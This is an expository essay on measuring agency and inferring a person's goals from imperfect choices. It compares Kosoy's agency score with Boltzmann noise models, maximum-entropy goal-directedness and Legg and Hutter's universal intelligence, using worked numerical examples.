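Kosoy compares writing the circuit to training a system, and running it to using the system afterwards. Her penalty is a weighted sum of the program's length and the logarithms of the times taken to write and run the circuit, with a suggested weight of 1 for length. She uses logarithms so that a brute-force search over n bits adds roughly as much to the penalty as writing n bits into the program. If time also has a weight of 1, searching through all 2²⁰ lists of answers adds about 20 bits, the same as storing the best list.

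A policy can now be much more complex than its goal, as long as finding good actions is harder than recognizing good results. In chess, for example, the rules and the definition of a win fit on a page, but playing well takes either a long search or a lot of stored knowledge. Comparing two prices takes almost no computation, so someone who did nothing but buy the cheaper brand would still score about zero. That low score may matter less for real people, because the observer judges the whole policy, and living on a small income for forty years takes much more than comparing prices.

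Kosoy first thought that penalising computation was the only solution, but later noticed that an uncomputable prior also works. ADAM uses the Solomonoff prior, which mixes all computable environments and gives more weight to those with short programs. The inequality above fails for this prior because no program can calculate ζ.

The commenter who suspected that some obvious agents would still get low scores was thinking of programs that approximate the ideal policy for U. Such a program does better the longer we let it run, and even an enormous limit on its running time can have a short description. For example, the Ackermann function A(k, k) grows so fast that its value at k = 4 far exceeds the number of atoms in the universe. A program with A(k, k) as its limit takes about K(U) + log₂ k bits plus a constant. Its net score on U is therefore at most about log₂ k plus a constant, even though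 it might pursue U far better than any human could.

Kosoy replied, under *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda*, that she was well aware of this and expected the version of ADAM that doesn't penalise computation to be only a toy model. So the uncomputable prior mainly makes the theory easier to study, and a realistic measure for people would have to penalise computation. Kosoy doesn't specify how large the penalties should be. This is a gap, because their size affects how much credit people get for thinking quickly or remembering a lot, and so which goals fit them best.

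### How much the programming language matters

A description that is short in one programming language may be long in another. The difference is at most the length of a program that translates between the two languages, but that program can be arbitrarily long. Mindermann and Armstrong note that we could invent a language in which the symbol "0" describes the true planner and reward, and every other pair has an extremely long description. They avoid this by considering only languages in which a few basic operations, such as reversing two signs, have short programs. How to define a reasonable language in general is a long-standing open problem.

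An older measure of intelligence is much more sensitive to the choice of language. Legg and Hutter scored a policy by its expected reward across all computable environments, giving simpler environments more weight. AIXI gets the highest possible score on this measure. Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, showed that the measure is "entirely subjective" and that an unlucky choice of language can make AIXI misbehave drastically. In one case Kosoy describes, AIXI repeats a single action forever because it expects any other action to lead to an inescapable hell.

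ADAM does not have this problem. An agent's beliefs can come from any language M, but the score includes a penalty for describing M, so changing the language used for the descriptions changes the score by at most a constant. If the observer instead treats the agent's beliefs as known, the score is stable only if we keep the prior over environments fixed and change just the language used to measure goals and policies.

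Whether a constant matters depends on which goals we are comparing. The real goal's lead over the copying goal grows with every new choice, so with enough data that lead will exceed any constant. But its lead over the goal with exceptions stays at a few bits. A language that could list exceptions in fewer bits could eliminate that lead, and no amount of data would restore it.

Kosoy expects the inferred goal to stay fairly stable under a change of language for policies with very high scores. She does not expect this for every policy, and writes that there is "no canonical way to ascribe a utility function to a rock".

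### Whether a highly competent agent has only one goal

In 2020, Kosoy conjectured that sufficiently intelligent agents have well-defined goals. Suppose a policy scores highly under two accounts of its goal and beliefs. The conjecture was that the best policy under one account would be nearly the best under the other, and that we could make the difference as small as we liked by requiring a high enough score.

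A commenter objected that this would not identify the goal, because two different utility functions can have the same best policy. Kosoy answered that the aim isn't necessarily to identify the goal, because an assistant only has to behave in a way that serves it. Two goals that always lead to the same behaviour are therefore equally useful. She added that her formal statement was probably false, but that another version might work.

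According to the 2023 version, which considers only ideal agents, two computable utility functions that share an AIXI policy are "locally equivalent". This means that for any complete course of events, there is some point such that, among all courses of events identical up to that point, the functions differ only by a positive multiple and an added constant. Kosoy did not require the functions to match everywhere, because small changes in reward that happen only a limited number of times may not affect the best policy.

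This version also failed. In *All of Frank_R's Comments + Replies*, Frank_R asked whether an increasing but non-linear transformation of the utilities would leave the best policy unchanged. Kosoy said no, because the transformation changes the expected utilities. For instance, an agent that values money in proportion to the amount is indifferent between £5 and a 50% chance of £10, but if we square its utilities, it prefers the gamble. Frank_R also asked whether we could slightly change the utilities of situations that the best policy never reaches. If some strange position in Go were worth −1.01 instead of −1, the winning strategy would probably stay the same.

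Kosoy agreed that this showed the conjecture was "obviously false". We can take any utility function with values between 0 and 1, choose an action that the best policy never takes, and set the utility of everything after it to 0. This can only lower the value of the unused action, so the policy is still the best one. But the new function gives the same utility to all the outcomes that follow that action, while the old one may have ranked them.

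An assistant can't always ignore these unvisited situations. It may have more options than the person, or be better at using them, so it may have reason to take an action that she always avoided. Her behaviour then provides little evidence about how good the results would be. The penalty on complicated goals helps somewhat, because a goal needs extra bits to single out an action and set the value of everything after it to zero.

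Kosoy suggested several repairs. We could consider only goals that depend on the agent's observations and not on its actions, or only instrumental reward functions, which depend on how the environment would respond to whatever the agent did next. We could also compare the two goals only in situations that the policy reaches, but she notes that this might be too weak for superimitation. Or we could require the policy to be optimal even after actions it would never take, although it is unclear how to extend this to agents with finite scores.

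Limiting goals to observations is not enough by itself. Suppose two agents both want the same observation to repeat for as long as possible from the start. After k repetitions, the first agent's utility is 1 − 2^(−k) and the second's is 1 − 3^(−k). Under reasonable assumptions about the prior, the best policy for both is to take one particular action forever. But the agents would disagree about some gambles. Given a choice between one repetition for certain and a 70 per cent chance of two (otherwise none), only the first would gamble.

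This counterexample refutes the repaired conjecture as worded, but it is little evidence about highly competent agents, because a policy of always doing the same thing takes only a few bits to describe and so scores close to zero. Policies with very high scores might still have nearly determinate goals, and Kosoy's article now includes a note that other versions of the conjecture might be true.

Even a proof for ideal agents would leave a difficulty that *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* acknowledges. The observer could presumably infer the goal almost perfectly only as the agent's score grows without limit, but such an agent is already optimal, so there is nothing left to improve. If the agent's score is finite, errors in the inferred goal might cancel out whatever the assistant gained by pursuing it more competently. Kosoy proposes giving the assistant some other advantage, such as more available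 actions or faster hardware, so that it could help even someone who already made the best use of what she had.

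## How the method differs from assuming random noise

Most researchers who infer goals from imperfect behaviour use a noise model instead of ranking policies. The two approaches give similar results on the twenty choices, but different results when the stakes vary or the same mistake recurs.

### The Boltzmann model

In the Boltzmann model, the probability that a person chooses an option is proportional to exp(βV), where V is the option's value to her. So for an option o,

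P(o) = exp(βV(o)) / Σ exp(βV(o′)),

where the sum covers all the options she has. The number β, often called the rationality coefficient, controls how reliably she picks better options. If β is 0 she chooses at random, and as β grows she almost always picks the best. With two options, only β times the difference in value matters. If one option is better by 1 and β is 2.2, she picks it nine times in ten.

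The formula comes from mathematical psychology. As Bobu, Scobee and colleagues (2020) explain in *LESS is More*, under Duncan Luce's choice axiom each option has a positive weight, and the chance of choosing it is its share of the total weight. If the weight is the exponential of the option's value, we get the Boltzmann model. Economists derive the same formula by assuming that a person always picks the option that seems best, after random errors from a Gumbel distribution have shifted each option's value.

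Brian Ziebart and colleagues justified the model differently in their work on maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning, which began in 2008. Suppose we know only how much expected utility a person achieves. Many policies would achieve that much. By the principle of maximum entropy, we should assume the most random of them, because any other choice would add an assumption we can't support. For a single decision, the most random policy is the Boltzmann policy.

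In *When Humans Aren't Optimal*, Kwon, Biyik and colleagues attribute the model's popularity in robotics to its simplicity. It is also flexible. *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* (2026) applies one formula to demonstrations, comparisons, corrections of a robot's movements and decisions to switch the robot off, since each is a choice from a set of options. β is also easy to fit, because the best value is the one at which the model predicts exactly the expected utility that the person achieved.

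### Fitting noise to the twenty choices

If a right answer is worth 1 and a wrong one 0, the model gives every answer the same chance of being wrong. She got two of twenty wrong, so the best-fitting chance is 10 per cent. The probability of her exact list is then 0.9¹⁸ × 0.1², or about 1 in 666. With coin tosses it would be 1 in 1,048,576, so the model fits her answers about 10.6 bits better than random choice does. Her agency score was 12.3 bits, because only 211 of the 1,048,576 possible lists do at least as well as hers.

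The noise model scores lower because it also gives some probability to lists worse than hers. With a 10 per cent error rate, someone makes three or more errors in twenty choices about 32 per cent of the time. A person who draws at random from the best 211 lists never makes that many, so her list has a probability of 1 in 211 instead of 1 in 666. The difference is 1.7 bits, and it grows slowly with more data. For 20 errors in 200 choices it is about 3.3 bits, out of more than a hundred.

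Garrabrant's measure also gave 10.6 bits for this list. The results match because the smallest sufficient change to the coin tosses is the Boltzmann model with the best β.

A gap of 1.7 bits can still matter when two goals are close. In the shopping example, the goal of buying the cheaper brand took 5 bits to describe, and the same goal with the shopper's two errors listed as exceptions took 15. With the best-fitting noise, the simpler goal's lead shrinks from 2.3 bits to 0.6.

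This comparison is a little unfair to the simpler goal, because the observer picks the error rate after seeing the answers. *Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGill and Legg, 2018) instead averages over all error rates, where the error rate is the probability that the agent takes something other than a best action. It treats every rate from 0 to 1 as equally likely. For the twenty choices, this makes every number of errors from 0 to 20 equally likely, and all lists with the same number of errors equally likely. Her list is one of 190 with the same number of errors, so its probability is 1/21 × 1/190, or 1 in 3,990.

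| Method | Cheaper brand | Cheaper brand with two exceptions | Lead of the simpler goal after description length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noise, best-fitting error rate | 10.6 bits | 20 bits | 0.6 bits |
| Noise, averaged over error rates | 8.0 bits | 15.6 bits | 2.4 bits |
| Agency score | 12.3 bits | 20 bits | 2.3 bits |

Averaging penalizes the goal with exceptions more, because that goal fits perfectly only if the error rate is zero, which is one end of the range. So the ranking and the averaged noise model give nearly the same gap between the two goals, although their scores for each goal differ by about 4 bits.

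When there are only two options, the averaged model also gives 8.0 bits to the goal of buying the more expensive brand, even though she made 18 errors by that standard. This happens because the model allows error rates above one half. An observer could prevent it by considering only error rates below one half, a restriction the ranking doesn't need.

### Agents and devices

Orseau and colleagues designed their model to judge whether a system is an agent or a "device", which is a direct rule for turning inputs into outputs. If we describe the part of the Go program AlphaGo that suggests moves as a device, we get a huge list of apparently arbitrary numbers, but we can describe its goal in a few words. Kosoy makes the same comparison between the complexity of a policy and the complexity of its goal.

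One test of the method used a triangle moving around a grid with four coloured balloons. The triangle could be modelled as an agent heading for one of the balloons, or as a device reacting to its last move and whatever was in front of it. When the triangle ran in circles for 25 steps, the device model fitted better by about 28 bits. When it took 66 steps to reach the blue balloon, although 36 would have been enough, the agent model still fitted better by about 17 bits. Reaching a balloon that is hard to get to is good evidence of a goal, even if the route is poor.

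In another run, the triangle set off towards the magenta balloon and then went to the green one. No single goal explained this well, and the device account did better by 40 bits. But when the agent account allowed occasional changes of goal, it did better by 49 bits. Xu and Rivera (2024), in *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems*, point out that these tests covered only small grids.

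Orseau and colleagues also encountered the problem with short search programs. If a device can be any program, it can be one that plans towards the goal, so describing an agent as a device never takes more than a fixed number of extra bits. Like Kosoy, they suggest penalising computing time.

### The size of a mistake

The Boltzmann model needs to know how much better one option is than another, while the ranking needs only the order of the policies. (Working out that order can still depend on the sizes of the utilities, because when outcomes are uncertain we have to average them.)

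Suppose nineteen of the twenty choices are worth £1 each and the last is worth £100, and the person gets all the small ones right and the large one wrong. An observer who sets β at 2.2 per pound, to match a 10 per cent error rate on £1 choices, would expect the large mistake about once in 10⁹⁵ attempts, and would conclude that she didn't want money. If the observer instead ranks her list of choices against all possible lists, the half that get the large choice right do better than hers, so she scores 1 bit. That is hardly any evidence that she wants money, but it isn't evidence that she doesn't. If the observer refits β to all twenty choices, the best value is 0 and the noise model gives no evidence either way.

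The sizes of people's mistakes are worth using if people make large mistakes less often than small ones. Kwon and colleagues asked people to choose between stopping at a traffic light and driving on, with fines attached to each. People chose the better action in 93 per cent of trials when the expected rewards were far apart, but often chose the worse one when the rewards were close.

Random errors can reveal how strongly someone prefers one thing to another. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) studies people who are still finding out what they like. If a person's choices settle into a Boltzmann pattern with a known β, an observer can recover the sizes of her rewards from how often she picks each option. If the observer instead assumes only that her average loss shrinks towards zero, the observer can learn at most which action is best.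 A ranking relies on a similarly weak assumption, so it should also reveal less about the strength of preferences.

But the observer has to know β, because doubling every utility and halving β leaves the predictions unchanged. The observer can infer only the product of β and the utilities from choices alone.

### Maximum entropy goal-directedness

MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, turn the noise model into a measure that does not depend on the scale of the utilities. For a utility function U, they take every level of expected utility that some policy could reach, and find the most random policy that reaches it. Maximum entropy goal-directedness, or MEG, is the success of the best of these policies at predicting the actual one:

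MEG(π) = max over π′ of E[ Σ ( log π′(a) − log(1/n) ) ].

Here π′ ranges over those most random policies, the sum runs over the decisions, a is the action the person takes at each decision, and n is the number of actions available. The expectation is over what happens when she follows π. Subtracting log(1/n) gives acting at random a score of zero.

The paper's example is a mouse with cheese either to its left or to its right. If the mouse always goes to the cheese, its MEG is 0.69 nats, or 1 bit. If it goes to the cheese 80 per cent of the time, its MEG is 0.19 nats, or 0.28 bits. For the person with twenty choices, MEG is the 10.6 bits given earlier.

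A mouse that always runs away from the cheese also scores 0.69, because MEG allows negative values of β. MacDermott and colleagues accept this because such consistent failure is unlikely to be an accident, but they note that one could make the score negative for any policy that does worse than chance. Inferring what a person wants would require that change.

The tests of MEG used CliffWorld, a 4 by 10 grid in which an agent crosses from one top corner to the other while wind sometimes pushes it towards a cliff along the top row. The goal square is worth 10, a cliff square −10 and any other square −1. In one experiment, the optimal policies for goal regions of one, two, three and four squares scored 37.8, 21.4, 16.8 and 18.9 nats. Larger regions are easier goals, and they generally gave less evidence, although the score rose slightly from three squares to four. A ranking of policies would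 also give less evidence for an easier goal, because more policies do well on it.

In the other experiment, the agent took random actions some of the time. MEG for the true reward was only 2.4 nats at a random-action rate of 10 per cent, and 0.2 at 50 per cent. At the 10 per cent rate, a neural network trained to find the utility function that best predicted the behaviour found one that scored 26.1 nats, more than ten times as much as the true reward. The cliff may explain the difference. A Boltzmann agent that usually moved sensibly would almost never step off a cliff, so the model can account for a few such steps only by treating the agent as careless everywhere.

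An observer who chose goals by MEG alone would choose the fitted function over the true one, because it would score higher. MEG does not penalise complicated goals, but it lets the researcher exclude the copying goal by restricting which variables the utility function may depend on. For example, the function may depend on the agent's position but not its actions.

### Making the same mistake again

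The Boltzmann model assumes that a person's errors in separate decisions are independent. *The Boltzmann Policy Distribution* (Laidlaw and Dragan, 2022) gives the example of someone who has three routes to work and takes route A four days in a row, although route B is shorter. If we already know that she wants to get to work quickly, those four days don't change the model's prediction that she will take route B on the fifth.

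Assuming random noise can also lead an observer to infer the wrong goal. Suppose the shopper meets each of her twenty choices ten times and always answers the same way. The noise model counts her two repeated mistakes as 20 errors in 200 decisions. Under this model, the goal of buying the cheaper brand fits her choices 106 bits better than random choice does. A goal that includes the two exceptions fits them 200 bits better than random choice and takes only ten more bits to describe, so the observer would conclude that she wanted to make both mistakes.

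A ranking avoids this if the reference distribution contains only policies that give the same answer each time a question is repeated. There are still 1,048,576 such policies, and 211 of them do at least as well as hers, so the simpler goal keeps its lead of 2.3 bits. If the reference distribution used a separate coin toss for each of the 200 decisions, the goal with exceptions would win by about 80 bits. Judging whole policies is therefore not enough without a suitable reference distribution. A simplicity prior helps, because a policy that keeps changing its answers usually takes longer to describe.

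Laidlaw and Dragan keep the exponential formula but apply it to whole policies. In their Boltzmann policy distribution, the probability of a policy π is proportional to its probability under a base distribution times exp(βJ(π)), where J(π) is the policy's expected total reward. The base distribution plays the same role as the reference distribution in a ranking, and they chose one that gives more weight to consistent policies. In the model, a person draws one policy and keeps to it, so after she has taken route A a few times, the model predicts that she will take it again.

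The policy distribution was tested on recordings of pairs of people playing Overcooked, a game in which two cooks make and deliver soup. The model was given the aim of the game but no examples of human play, and it predicted each player's next action from what had happened so far in a game of about three minutes. In all three kitchens, the ordinary Boltzmann model predicted no better than chance, while the policy distribution did nearly as well as a model trained to imitate other people in the same kitchens.

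The result is less clear-cut than it sounds, because most of the recorded actions were "stay", which does nothing. A model could do well by mostly predicting "stay", so even one that knew nothing about the aim of the game seemed almost as good as the policy distribution. The Boltzmann model did better when those actions were left out, but the policy distribution still beat it.

Laidlaw and Dragan also trained artificial partners with each model. Those trained with the policy distribution worked better than those trained with the Boltzmann model, but the "human" they worked with was simulated. The reward was known throughout, so the experiments do not test whether the policy distribution is better for inferring goals. Laidlaw and Dragan expect that it would be, arguing that a model that can't explain behaviour when the reward is given is unlikely to recover the reward from behaviour.

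### Predicting the next action

Noise models are clearly better for predicting what a person will do next. For the person with twenty choices, the fitted model gives a 90 per cent chance that she will get a twenty-first right. We can use a ranking to infer what she probably wants and how well she pursues it, but to get the probability of any action we also need an assumption about how she came by her policy. If she drew it at random from the best 211 lists, her chance of error on any one choice would be 9.5 per cent.

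For the same reason, a noise model can be applied directly to a few observed actions. The ranking requires the person's whole policy, so an observer who has seen only ten of the twenty answers must first infer the other ten.

Predictions also let researchers find out when a model is wrong. Kwon and colleagues had people build one of two towers from cups. A stable tower earned 20 points for certain. An unstable one earned 105 points but collapsed 80 per cent of the time, so it was worth 21 on average. Whatever the value of β, the Boltzmann model predicts that at least half of people will choose the unstable tower, but most participants built the stable one. A model that included risk aversion predicted their choices much better. An agency score would only have been lower, without showing that the model was wrong, and the observer might not have noticed that the mistakes all ran in one direction.

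### Duplicated options

Both methods are sensitive to how we count options. Suppose a person can pass an obstacle on the left or on the right, and the two routes are equally good. The Boltzmann model gives each a probability of one half. If we add two more routes on the right that are nearly the same as the existing one, the probability of going left falls to one quarter, even though nothing she cares about has changed.

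Bobu and colleagues tested this with 80 people recruited online and excluded three for inattention. When there was one good route on each side, 47.5 per cent went left. From that figure, the Boltzmann model predicts that 23 per cent will go left after the two extra routes appear on the right, but 41 per cent did. Their own model, LESS, gives each route less weight the more similar routes there are, and it predicted no change from 47.5 per cent. The result differed significantly from the Boltzmann prediction but not from the LESS prediction, although only 37 people saw the larger set of routes.

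Duplicate answers affect a ranking because they change the share of policies that do well. Suppose each of the twenty choices offers three equivalent wrong answers instead of one. Random choice is now wrong three times in four, and a person who makes two errors scores 29.2 bits instead of 12.3. With three equivalent right answers and one wrong one, she scores only 3.5 bits, although her competence is the same in every case.

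Duplicates would do little harm if they changed the scores of all candidate goals equally, but options that are equivalent for one goal may be quite different for another. An observer could borrow the idea behind LESS and give similar policies less weight in the reference distribution. A simplicity prior might already do some of this, because specifying which of several similar routes someone follows takes extra bits.

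### Estimating how rational a person is

Current reward learning still relies mainly on the Boltzmann model. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, a common way of training language models, people say which of two responses they prefer. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) describes the standard procedure, which fits rewards to these comparisons with the Bradley–Terry model, the Boltzmann model for two options. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (2026) derives the Bradley–Terry model from Gumbel errors with scale 1, which fixes β at 1. *PEBS* (2026) notes that the standard method also pools the comparisons of many people as if they shared one reward.

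Methods that learn from demonstrations usually require the designer to choose β, the demonstrator's assumed level of rationality. *Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tested what happens when that choice is wrong. It simulated demonstrators in small grids at four levels of rationality, from random to optimal, and tried all four corresponding values of β on each. With little data, the method did best when β understated the demonstrator's rationality. The paper left estimating β from the data to future work. Theorems about other errors in the noise model are less reassuring.

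Some researchers estimate β for each person. *Eliciting Truthful Feedback for Preference-Based Learning via the VCG Mechanism* (2025) estimates the product of β and a person's utilities, then estimates β separately to divide it out. Others let β vary with the situation, as Lerner (2024) does in *Boltzmann State-Dependent Rationality*. *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (2026) lowers β for judgements that are likely to be unreliable, so that they count for less. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical survey, considers one β per person useful but too limited, because it stays the same in every context.

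*RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) offers some evidence for that view. It looked for traits that predict how inconsistently people judge responses. Demographic and psychological information helped very little, and inconsistency seemed to depend on the combination of person and topic. If so, no single β describes a person. An agency score doesn't assume that one does, since a policy can be careful about money and careless about health and still rank high overall. But calculating the score requires a person's whole policy, and comparing responses reveals only a small part of it.

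## Judging competence by what the person could have known

Suppose a forecast gives a 60 per cent chance of rain, and someone takes an umbrella to work. Count the nuisance of carrying it as a loss of 1, and getting soaked as a loss of 10. The day stays dry, so she loses 1 when she could have lost nothing. She still chose well given the forecast, because leaving the umbrella at home would have meant an average loss of 6.

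An observer who judged her by the actual weather might conclude that she likes carrying umbrellas. To avoid this, we can measure competence as an average over a prior over environments, meaning the probability she assigns, before acting, to each way the world might be. The observer works out how well her policy, which covers what she does after every forecast, would do in each possible world and weights the results by those probabilities. If she takes the umbrella whenever the chance of rain is above 10 per cent, nobody without advance knowledge of the weather could do better.

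### Regret and shortfall

Suppose a prize worth 1 is behind one of two doors, and the person knows only that it is behind the left door with probability 0.7. Her best choice is the left door, which wins 0.7 on average. Someone who knew where the prize was would always win 1, so her regret is 0.3. Her shortfall, the expected utility she loses compared with the best policy for someone who knows no more than she does, is 0. If she chose the right door, her regret would be 0.7 and her shortfall 0.4.

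The agency score ranks policies by their expected utility under the prior, so a policy with no shortfall gets the highest possible score. Ranking policies by regret would give the same order, because regret exceeds shortfall by 0.3 whichever door she picks. The difference matters when a method needs an absolute standard. An observer who accepted only goals for which the person had almost no regret would conclude that someone who chose the left door didn't want the prize.

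Ranking policies by what actually happened does change the order. Suppose she faces twenty such pairs of doors and always goes left. This is the best of the 1,048,576 possible lists of choices given what she could have known, so she scores 20 bits. If the prize turns out to be on the left fourteen times, which is the average, 60,460 of those lists would have found at least as many prizes as hers. She would score only 4.1 bits if the lists were ranked by prizes found.

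*The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* points out that regret also depends on how we describe the uncertainty. If we treat "the prize is on the left" and "the prize is on the right" as separate hypotheses, choosing left has an average regret of 0.3. If we have a single hypothesis, that someone places the prize at random and puts it on the left 70 per cent of the time, choosing left is the best policy for that hypothesis, so it has no regret. Each policy's expected utility is the same under both descriptions. Kosoy calls the first kind of uncertainty epistemic, since it concerns facts an agent might learn, and the second aleatoric, since it comes from chance.

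Someone who has forgotten the four-digit code to her phone will need about 5,000 attempts on average, if the phone allows unlimited attempts, and a genius would need just as many. Her regret is large when measured against someone who knows the code, but her shortfall is zero as long as she never tries the same code twice. Kosoy suggests counting information that can only come from brute force as aleatoric, so that regret measures only what a better learner could have found out.

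People also care about things they never observe. A donor who pays for mosquito nets may never learn whether they prevented any cases of malaria. In describing her goal, we could replace the actual benefit with its expected value, given what she can see. *Reinforcement learning with imperceptible rewards* shows that this kind of replacement preserves the expected utility of every policy but can change its average regret. In the paper's example, the best actions under two hypotheses are opposite, and no experiment can reveal which hypothesis is true. The donor should do the same thing under either description of her goal, which is a good reason to judge her by expected utility.

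### Mistakes that nobody can undo

Regret is most useful when people can learn from their mistakes. If the person chooses between the same two doors every day and the prize is always behind the same one, she learns where it is after a single wrong choice, so her average regret per day shrinks towards zero. Learning theorists try to prove regret bounds, which guarantee something like this in every world a learner might face.

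No such guarantee exists if a mistake is permanent. Suppose the first door she chooses locks behind her for 1,000 days, and she gets either a prize worth 1 every day or nothing at all. Whatever she does, even if she tosses a coin, her expected regret is at least 500 in one of the two possible worlds. *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* uses an example of this form to show that even AIXI satisfies no regret bound across all computable environments. Many real mistakes are irreversible, such as jumping off a cliff. Dealing with other people adds more, because people remember how they were treated.

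Shortfall still makes sense in these cases. If the prize is on the left with probability 0.7, someone who goes left and gets nothing for 1,000 days has made a competent choice. But Kosoy notes that when some mistakes are irreversible, even approximating the best policy is NP-hard, so no known method does it efficiently in general. This is a smaller problem for ranking policies than for measuring how far someone falls short of the optimum, because we can compare two policies without knowing the best one.

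Another standard allows for caution. It compares a person with the best policy that uses only actions she already knows are safe, or could discover to be safe by trying those. By this standard, someone who never eats unfamiliar mushrooms is no less competent for avoiding them if she had no safe way of finding out which were edible, and the observer has no reason to conclude that she dislikes mushrooms. Kosoy has suggested this approach for learning agents, although she expects that agents with rich beliefs about the world could identify safe actions only approximately.

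### Averaging over every computable world

The odds were given in the examples with the umbrella and the doors, but no forecast covers everything that might happen in a person's life. Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, proposed an average over a much wider range of possibilities. They wanted a measure that would work for any machine. IQ scores would not do, because they compare a person with other people, and some machines might be many orders of magnitude more capable than others. Their measure gives a policy π the score

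Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) V(π, μ),

where the sum covers all computable environments μ, K(μ) is an environment's description length, and V(π, μ) is the total reward, between 0 and 1, that the policy can expect there.

It makes some sense to judge people across many environments. Kosoy points out that evolution selected humans for tasks such as gathering berries and running away from lions, yet they can also write code and design rockets. But she also notes that a policy can do well on average across possible worlds without doing especially well in the actual one. A person closely adapted to their own surroundings might therefore get less credit than they deserve.

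*The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* criticizes Legg and Hutter's measure for depending on the choice of programming language and for assuming that we already know what the agent wants. The second criticism matters more for inferring goals. Legg and Hutter took reward-based testing from research on animals, where experimenters cannot explain a task and must guide the animal with food. They acknowledge that such tests do not separate solving a task from finding out what the task is. In their measure, the agent receives rewards as part of its observations and is assumed to want them. A mother who deliberately loses to her child at chess would therefore score badly in an environment that rewarded winning. Kosoy's measures also average over environments, but they search for the goal and beliefs under which the policy looks most competent.

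### What a superstition costs

An observer could excuse any behaviour by attributing contrived beliefs to the person, so Kosoy's 2020 definition imposes a penalty of D(ζ₀‖ζ) bits on beliefs ζ that differ from the standard prior ζ₀. If ζ puts weight w on the standard prior and the rest on a superstition, the penalty is at most log₂(1/w) bits. The penalty is infinite if ζ gives zero probability to something that has positive probability under ζ₀.

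Suppose the shopper from the earlier example bought the cheaper brand eighteen times out of twenty, and that both times she didn't, the cheaper product had a 13 in its price. She gave up a saving of £1 each time. Perhaps she believes that such products may break, which would cost her £10. Avoiding them is sensible if she thinks the chance of this is more than 10 per cent, so she can keep almost 90 per cent of her probability on ordinary beliefs. Attributing this belief to her removes both errors and raises her agency score from 12.3 bits to 20, for a penalty of only about 0.15 bits.

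The charge would be larger if she had less to lose. If a broken product cost her £1.25, she would have to be more than 80 per cent sure, and the charge would be about 2.3 bits. If it cost her £1, she would have to be certain just to break even, and the charge would be infinite. So explaining someone's behaviour by a slight fear of something terrible adds a much smaller charge than explaining it by near-certainty about something unlikely.

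A finite charge also means that evidence can change the person's mind. If she is 99.9 per cent sure of a superstition, the charge is about 10 bits, and roughly 10 bits of evidence would bring her back to even odds. Kosoy intended the charge to exclude dogmatic beliefs, and in this sense it does.

However, the penalty for attributing a strange belief to someone depends on how strongly she holds it, not on how complicated it is, which seems to leave a gap in the 2020 definition. Suppose an observer assumes that a person is 90 per cent sure that any departure from her actual policy will lead to disaster, and leaves the other 10 per cent on the standard prior. The penalty is at most about 3.3 bits, however long her policy is. If the disaster is bad enough, even an arbitrary policy becomes the best way to pursue a simple goal. Kosoy wrote that her definition prevented people from hiding the policy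 in the prior, but this example appears to do so with only a small penalty.

Her 2023 measure does not have this gap, because it penalizes beliefs by the length of their description. The belief that any departure from the policy leads to disaster can't be described without describing the policy, so it takes about as many bits as the copying goal. A belief that products with a 13 in the price tend to break might take 8 bits. This is slightly more than the 7.7 bits gained by removing the shopper's two errors, so the observer would have little reason to prefer either account.

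### Beliefs and goals that fit the same choices

A third account of the shopper is that she simply dislikes the number 13. This preference would take about as many bits to describe as the superstition, and it explains the same purchases. However, an assistant should buy the products for her if she thinks they will break and it knows they won't, but not if she dislikes the number.

Beliefs and goals are hard to separate even when nobody is superstitious. Suppose a woman is deciding whether to pay for work on her boiler that would prevent a breakdown. She may think there is a 50 per cent chance of a breakdown costing £10, or a 10 per cent chance of one costing £50. Her expected loss is £5 in both cases, so she will pay up to £5 for the work. Her choice depends only on the product of the probability and the loss, so an observer can't infer either one from it.

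The observer may be able to tell the two accounts apart by how she responds to evidence. Suppose a warning light comes on in 80 per cent of boilers that are about to break down and in 20 per cent of the others. If she started at 50 per cent, the light raises the probability to 80 per cent and her expected loss to £8. If she started at 10 per cent, it raises the probability to 31 per cent and her expected loss to about £15. An observer who has her whole policy knows how much she would pay after seeing the light.

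This test assumes that a pound is worth the same to her whether or not the boiler breaks down. It may not be, since she might need money more urgently in a house without heating. Suppose a breakdown would cost £10, and compare these two accounts:

| | First account | Second account |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of a breakdown | 50% | 10% |
| Value of £1 if the boiler breaks down, compared with £1 if it does not | 1 | 9 |
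| Most she would pay for the work | £5 | £5 |
| Most she would pay after seeing the warning light | £8 | £8 |

No choice about the boiler can distinguish these accounts, because the lower probability in the second exactly offsets the higher value of money. No bet on a breakdown can distinguish them either. This remains true after any further evidence, because evidence changes the relative weight of the two outcomes by the same factor in both accounts.

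This is the problem of state-dependent utility, which Mark Schervish, Teddy Seidenfeld and Joseph Kadane analysed in 1990. Leonard Savage had derived both probabilities and utilities from a person's choices, but his axioms exclude only some kinds of state-dependence. For example, suppose that a dollar will be worth either 100 or 150 yen tomorrow, and that someone would be equally happy with either of two promises, one paying a dollar only if the rate is 100 yen and the other paying a dollar only if it is 150. Her choices fit a probability of 50 per cent for the 100-yen rate if a dollar has the same value to her at both rates, but 60 per cent if a yen does.

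Theorists can avoid this problem by assuming that utilities do not depend on the state of the world. *A Theory of Bayesian Decision Making* objects that this assumption entails a "substantial loss of generality". When an observer infers goals, the penalty on complicated goals similarly favours utilities that do not depend on the state, because describing money as worth nine times as much after a breakdown takes extra bits. But if the woman does value money that way, the simpler account gets both her beliefs and her goal wrong.

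An observer may not need to separate a person's probabilities from her utilities. To choose actions on her behalf, an assistant can use the product of each state's probability and utility. When it gets new evidence, it can multiply that product by the probability of the evidence in each state. This works as long as the assistant starts from her beliefs. *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* uses the same structure in its criterion for an aligned assistant, which must maximize the user's utility function as averaged over the user's own beliefs. Kosoy argues that the assistant can still know more than the user, since it can start from the same beliefs and observe more.

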